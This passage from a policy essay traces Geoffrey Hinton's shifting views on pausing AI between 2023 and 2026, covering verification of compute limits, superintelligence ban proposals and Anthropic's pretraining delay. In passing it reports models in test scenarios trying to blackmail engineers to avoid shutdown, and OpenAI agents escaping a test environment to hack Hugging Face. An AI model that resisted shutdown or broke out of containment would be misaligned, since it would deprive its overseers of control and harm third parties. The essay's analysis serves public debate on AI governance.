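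Hinton's reply to this objection dates from May 2023, when, according to Deseret News, he told the radio programme *The World* that people have to build these systems to find out what can go wrong with them. This would have been a better argument against a halt in 2015 than it is against one now. Researchers could hardly have studied how language models mislead people before there were models good enough to do it. But they now have plenty of models to study, with many known faults that nobody has fixed, so a halt at the present level would still leave them with enough work for some years.

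Some companies hope that AI will do the safety research itself, in which case more capable systems would bring the solution closer. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem, or trustworthy enough to rely on. They think the plan might work but call it an irresponsible gamble.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt that could last decades, and say that even five years might not be enough, so the six months proposed in the pause letter would be nearly useless to them except as a first step. They also estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, which supports what Hinton had said about China. A pause long enough to satisfy them would have to include China and, before long, everyone else.

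### Could rivals check that a pause was real?

In his interview with *The World*, Hinton said that countries can verify nuclear tests, but that with AI research it is "almost impossible to verify that some people are not doing it secretly".

Those who disagree start with the hardware, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips that very few companies can make. One Dutch company, ASML, builds all the machines that print the finest circuits, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, and three firms make the memory. An inspectorate could follow each new chip from the factory to the building where it will run.

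Under the MIRI proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that did this and also tracked down the chips already in use. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would check how the chips were being used. Developers would need approval for any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and larger runs would be illegal. To enforce the ban on research, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. They would have to watch only thousands or tens of thousands of people, because few have the skills to do the research.

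Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could control the chips they know about. The harder problem is finding hidden chips. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for a building of its size, so satellites can usually spot it. One automatic classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that level. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

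The table compares how visible a secret site would be with how long it would need to finish a forbidden training run. It assumes that each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, roughly half an H100's peak rate in low-precision arithmetic, and that the chips lose no speed by working together.

| Chips at the secret site | How visible it is | Time for 10²⁴ operations (MIRI's limit) | Time for 10²⁷ operations (Aguirre's limit) |
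|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Satellites usually find it, unless the owner conceals it | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Its cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | It fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | Over 300 years |

If the limit on computation is low, a cheat could exceed it in under two weeks at a site that satellites would probably miss, so inspectors would depend on sales records, informers and spies. Exceeding a high limit within a few months would take a very large site, which governments would have a good chance of finding. But a high limit also allows far more capable AI, and nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system takes.

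This gets worse every year as the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that now needs 100,000 chips for four months would need about 10,000 chips in two years and about 1,000 in four. This is the main reason they want to restrict research as well as training. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concedes that inspectors cannot check what people do on chips the inspectors have not found. Inspectors could still keep a secretly discovered method from being used on the largest known clusters, where it would have the most effect.

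Hinton's "almost impossible" is therefore about right for a small secret project but too strong for the largest training runs, though it may become right for those too if governments wait long enough. Verification would solve the problem of trust, but it would not create the political will for such an agreement, and Scher and colleagues say that governments do not yet have that will.

### The opposite criticism, that there is little to fear

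Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, rejects the premise that all these people share. He has argued for years that language models don't understand the physical world and cannot plan, and that a system can be intelligent without wanting to dominate. If he is right, a pause would give up benefits for nothing, and Hinton's alarm would be misplaced too. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton replied in July 2025 that language models were already behaving in worrying ways, such as trying to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. The blackmail took place in invented test scenarios. It is some evidence against LeCun, because it shows that a model can produce such a plan, but it does not show how often a model would try this in ordinary use.

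Huang made a blunter attack in 2026. At the time he ran NVIDIA, which sells the chips, so he had a great deal to lose from a pause. He resigned in November, according to the company. In July he called talk of the end of humanity "complete nonsense" and warned that overreaction could slow the adoption of AI, according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). In September he told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero, according to Dina's *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (2026). When the journalist Ezra Klein asked him about Hinton's estimate a few days later, Huang said that it was "not grounded on science" and that such predictions were hurtful because they might frighten young people out of going to college, according to Scribner's *Enough predictions* (2026). He also brought up Hinton's failed forecast about radiologists.

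Huang is right that nobody has measured the 10%. Hinton had told CNN in August that figures like his were a "wild guess", Scribner notes. But Huang's zero is also a guess, and a far more confident one. It also covers only the years to 2030, while Hinton's estimate covers the coming decades.

Huang does not oppose every kind of restraint, either. OpenAI's agents had recently escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Huang treated this as an engineering failure. He told Klein that laboratories should not ship products they cannot control, and that if they say they have no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". Huang thus assumes that somebody could shut a laboratory, even though he thinks the danger is small. Hinton, who thought the danger was large, believed in 2024 that nobody could even slow one down.

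Hinton answered Huang in *The Guardian* on 13 October 2026, saying that he was pointing to a serious risk and not predicting anything specific. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that people told of a 10% chance that a bus would crash would not get on it. This is a good answer to the complaint that the number is unscientific, because a passenger does not need a precise figure to decide not to board. It fits less well with his own earlier advice. A passenger can refuse to board and usually loses little by waiting for the next bus, whereas Hinton had said in 2023 and 2024 that the world could not refuse AI and would lose a great deal by waiting.

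## Does Hinton still hold this view?

Hinton mostly still holds this view, but he now asks for limits that he once thought it pointless to ask for. He did not sign the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause, yet he signed its *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025. Prince Harry and Steve Bannon also signed, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

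### A ban on one kind of AI

The prohibition would still allow most of Hinton's favourite uses of AI. Its preamble opens with the health and prosperity that AI tools may bring, and describes superintelligence as AI that could greatly outperform everyone at essentially all mental tasks. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, writes for the institute that the signatories want controllable tools for health, energy and education "rather than slowing down AI development". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, said the proposal only demanded adequate safety measures and was not even a moratorium "in the usual sense".

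Nine days later Hinton said on Bloomberg Television that he did not know whether he would stop AI if he could. The two positions are compatible, because Bloomberg's question was about all of AI. Someone can want superintelligence to wait for evidence that it is safe and still hesitate to give up AI cancer screening and tutoring. People also sign petitions that they expect to fail, so Hinton's signature does not show that he expected this one to succeed.

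Still, the Statement calls for more than the letter Hinton refused to sign. The letter proposed a six-month pause, whereas the prohibition has no end date and could last for decades. The Statement also doesn't specify who would decide that scientists agree, or how anyone would detect a secret project. In 2023 Hinton told PBS that a pause was not a sensible thing to ask for, but by October 2025 he was willing to ask for something at least as hard to get. The clearest change in his position is in what he asks for. He did not say that he now expected governments to agree.

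### The hope of a benevolent superintelligence

On 24 July 2025, three months before he signed, Hinton argued that AI could not be stopped. He was a guest on *One Decision*, a podcast about international affairs, where one of the hosts, Sir Richard Dearlove, a former head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, suggested a worldwide disarmament treaty for AI. In the transcript of the episode, *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), Hinton answers, "I don't think we can do that." He says the biggest difference is that AI is mostly very good, while nuclear weapons are "only good for blowing things up". He mentions one peaceful use, an American attempt to release natural gas in Colorado with atomic explosions, which "didn't work out too well". He concludes that nobody can stop AI "because there's so many good uses". He adds that AI is also much harder to monitor, since inspectors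 would need access to everyone's servers.

This version of the argument is fuller than the ones he gave to Bartlett in June and Bloomberg in October. Asked directly about a treaty, he combined the contrast about usefulness with the contrast about verification that he had drawn in 2023.

In July 2025 he was a little more hopeful about autonomous weapons. He said there was no way to stop countries from developing them, but that after some terrible use governments might agree to give them up, as they did with chemical weapons after the First World War.

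Hinton did not want to wait for a disaster in the case of superintelligence. His "only hope" was that researchers would find a way to make it benevolent, so that it would not want to get rid of people even though it could. He compared humanity to the owner of a cute tiger cub, who needs to be sure it won't want to kill anyone when it grows up.

Over the following months this hope turned into a proposal that AI should have "maternal instincts". Hinton explained it in an interview published on 30 December as *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025). The only case he knew of in which a much less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. The baby can do this because evolution made mothers care. A mother cannot bear the sound of her baby crying, and most mothers would not switch that feeling off if they could,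 because they know the baby would suffer. Hinton wants developers to build AI that cares about people in the same way, so that it would not change this even if it could rewrite its own code. If one such system went wrong, other AI mothers would have to restrain it.

He thought rival countries could work on this together. Each could test methods on its own best model and share what worked, without revealing how the model was built. He did not expect the United States to join while Donald Trump was president.

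The proposal doesn't include a method. Nobody knows how to make a neural network care about anything so reliably, and Hinton said in July that "we don't know how to do that". *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (TechNews, 2026) reports that he was still recommending the idea at a conference in New York in May 2026, and that cognitive scientists disputed it. The idea also fits awkwardly with the Statement he had signed, which requires scientists to agree that superintelligence will be controllable. Hinton told Zhao that keeping it subservient was a hopeless aim. These positions are consistent only if a baby's influence over its mother counts as control.

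The proposal also needs time, and Hinton told Zhao that AI was arriving faster than he had expected and that people might not have long enough to work out how to live with it. In 2024 he had offered safety research as the alternative to slowing down, but if that research may not finish in time, that is a reason to slow down.

### What Hinton said in 2026

By the summer of 2026, some of the people building AI were asking for a slowdown. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading laboratories signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). One signatory was Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, argued that AI's capabilities had outrun people's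 ability to understand and control it.

*Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) describes three steps that Amodei proposed. First, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with about as much access as its own risk teams. Second, the leading companies in democratic countries would agree on safety benchmarks and on limits to how fast capabilities advance. They would need government help to do this, including exemptions from competition law. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

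Hinton told ABC Radio in Australia that Amodei's warning was sensible. He said that nobody knows whether people can keep control of systems more intelligent than themselves, and that it would be foolish to build them until somebody has solved that problem. This is close to the Statement's demand, without the condition about public support. In February 2024 he had said that slowing AI down was "not feasible" and "not the main point". Calling a slowdown sensible does not strictly withdraw the claim that it is not feasible, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is not the main point.

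On 16 September he addressed a closed briefing for US senators, and he told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to act. Eight days later he gave an interview to *The Atlantic*, which Ma (2026) summarises in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. Hinton said that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes, and that its purpose was "not to stop people developing things" or getting rich by doing so. He wanted the government to have independent evaluators test models, and he said that senators had liked a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States.

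The FDA, however, can keep a new drug off the market. A company must first show that the drug is safe and effective, and many never pass. A similar rule for AI could hold back a powerful model for years if nobody could show that it was safe. But a rule that applied only to a model's release would miss some dangers. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face from a test environment. Drug regulators also decide whether a company may begin trials on people, and the equivalent for AI would be permission to train a model or to test it for dangerous abilities.

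Three weeks after endorsing a slowdown, Hinton was still arguing that AI as a whole was too useful to be stopped. On 6 October he was a guest on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*. According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the conversation, he repeatedly said that AI cannot really be stopped, because it is already too valuable in science, medicine and education and the economic interests behind it are too strong. He said that people should not refuse to use AI because of its risks. He also called for FDA-style approval and warned that governments might have only a year or two to prepare.

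A week later, on 13 October, he and Yoshua Bengio joined about 400 scientists in signing an open letter on containment, meaning the measures that keep an AI system inside the computers where its developers are testing it. Constantin reports that the signatories want an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack, and to record containment failures. A laboratory could meet such standards and go on building more powerful models as fast as before, so the letter is easier to reconcile with the usefulness argument than the Statement is. But the proposal depends on countries letting an international body investigate accidents at their leading companies. That would be less intrusive than the access to everyone's servers that Hinton had ruled out in 2025, though inspectors would presumably need some of that access.

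Hinton sounded most like he had changed his mind on 3 November, when he told *The Guardian* that humanity might have "been better off never developing" AI (Landymore, 2026, *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*). But he had told *The New Yorker* almost the same thing three years earlier, saying it was "not unreasonable" to think that people would be better off without AI. PauseAI quotes an undated remark that also sounds early, that "it might be quite sensible to just stop developing these things". This is probably the May 2023 comment that Brown paraphrased, in which Hinton went on to call the idea naive. Hinton has therefore doubted whether AI was worth the risk for as long as he has been warning about it publicly.

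In 2023 Hinton had said it was "far too late". But according to TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing*, he thought in 2026 that there was still time, although it might take a catastrophe to bring about proper regulation. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl", he told *The Guardian*. He was imagining an AI attack on the power supply that would bring down the financial system for a while, and he thought it might make world leaders other than Trump pay attention.

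Accidents like Chernobyl led some countries to restrict nuclear power even though it was useful, but they did not bring a worldwide halt. If Hinton expects an AI accident to have a similar effect, he is allowing that governments may restrict something useful once people are frightened enough, a possibility his comparison with nuclear weapons leaves out.

On 20 November, in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, Kennedy (2026) placed Hinton in what she called the "slow it down, fast" camp. Hinton asked whether it was better to join a company like Anthropic, in the hope that the most careful developer would get there first, or to "just try and slow everything down anyway". He told Channel 4 News that it was good that Anthropic warned people about the danger, but he was not convinced that it should carry on for fear that China would get there first. In May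 2023 he had given China as a reason for not signing the pause letter. He also said people were "not putting nearly enough effort" into learning to share the planet with superintelligence, a complaint he has made about safety research since 2023.

### Anthropic's delay

Ten days after that interview appeared, Amodei published the second part of his essay, which Lotz (2026) covered in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to align the model better and to protect its weights from theft, and that no accident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*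 that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to projects such as alignment. The company kept selling its existing models.

Amodei also wanted laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists Amodei's principles for legislation, which include outside audits and a speed limit. The limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human help.

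The delay is some evidence against the view that competition makes restraint impossible. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a great deal of money at stake accepted the delay when no law required it to. Employees' attitudes seem to have changed too. In 2023 OpenAI's staff helped force the board to take back Sam Altman. Three years later many people at the leading laboratories signed a request for a slowdown, although signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than leaving a job or giving up a bonus.

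It is much weaker evidence that anyone can slow AI as a whole. Rivals can keep training while Anthropic waits, so the same six weeks can make a company fall behind in the race and hardly change when somebody finishes it. In the earlier example with five developers, one developer stopping alone would only reduce the chance of disaster from 2.5% to 2%.

The delay is also about a quarter as long as the pause that the 2023 letter asked for, and Anthropic can end it whenever it likes. A delay that OpenAI, Google and the Chinese companies had to match would be a harder test of the feasibility claim. OpenAI and SpaceX, which also develops AI, have supported Anthropic's call, but supporting a slowdown does not commit them to limits that others can check. A proposal that Fudan University summarises would have laboratories in several countries stop together, subject to verification, because one that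 stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit working on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) in early September that some earlier temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

Hinton does not appear to have commented publicly on the delay as of 5 December 2026. He had already told *The Atlantic* in September that voluntary slowdowns by companies were better than nothing but not good enough.
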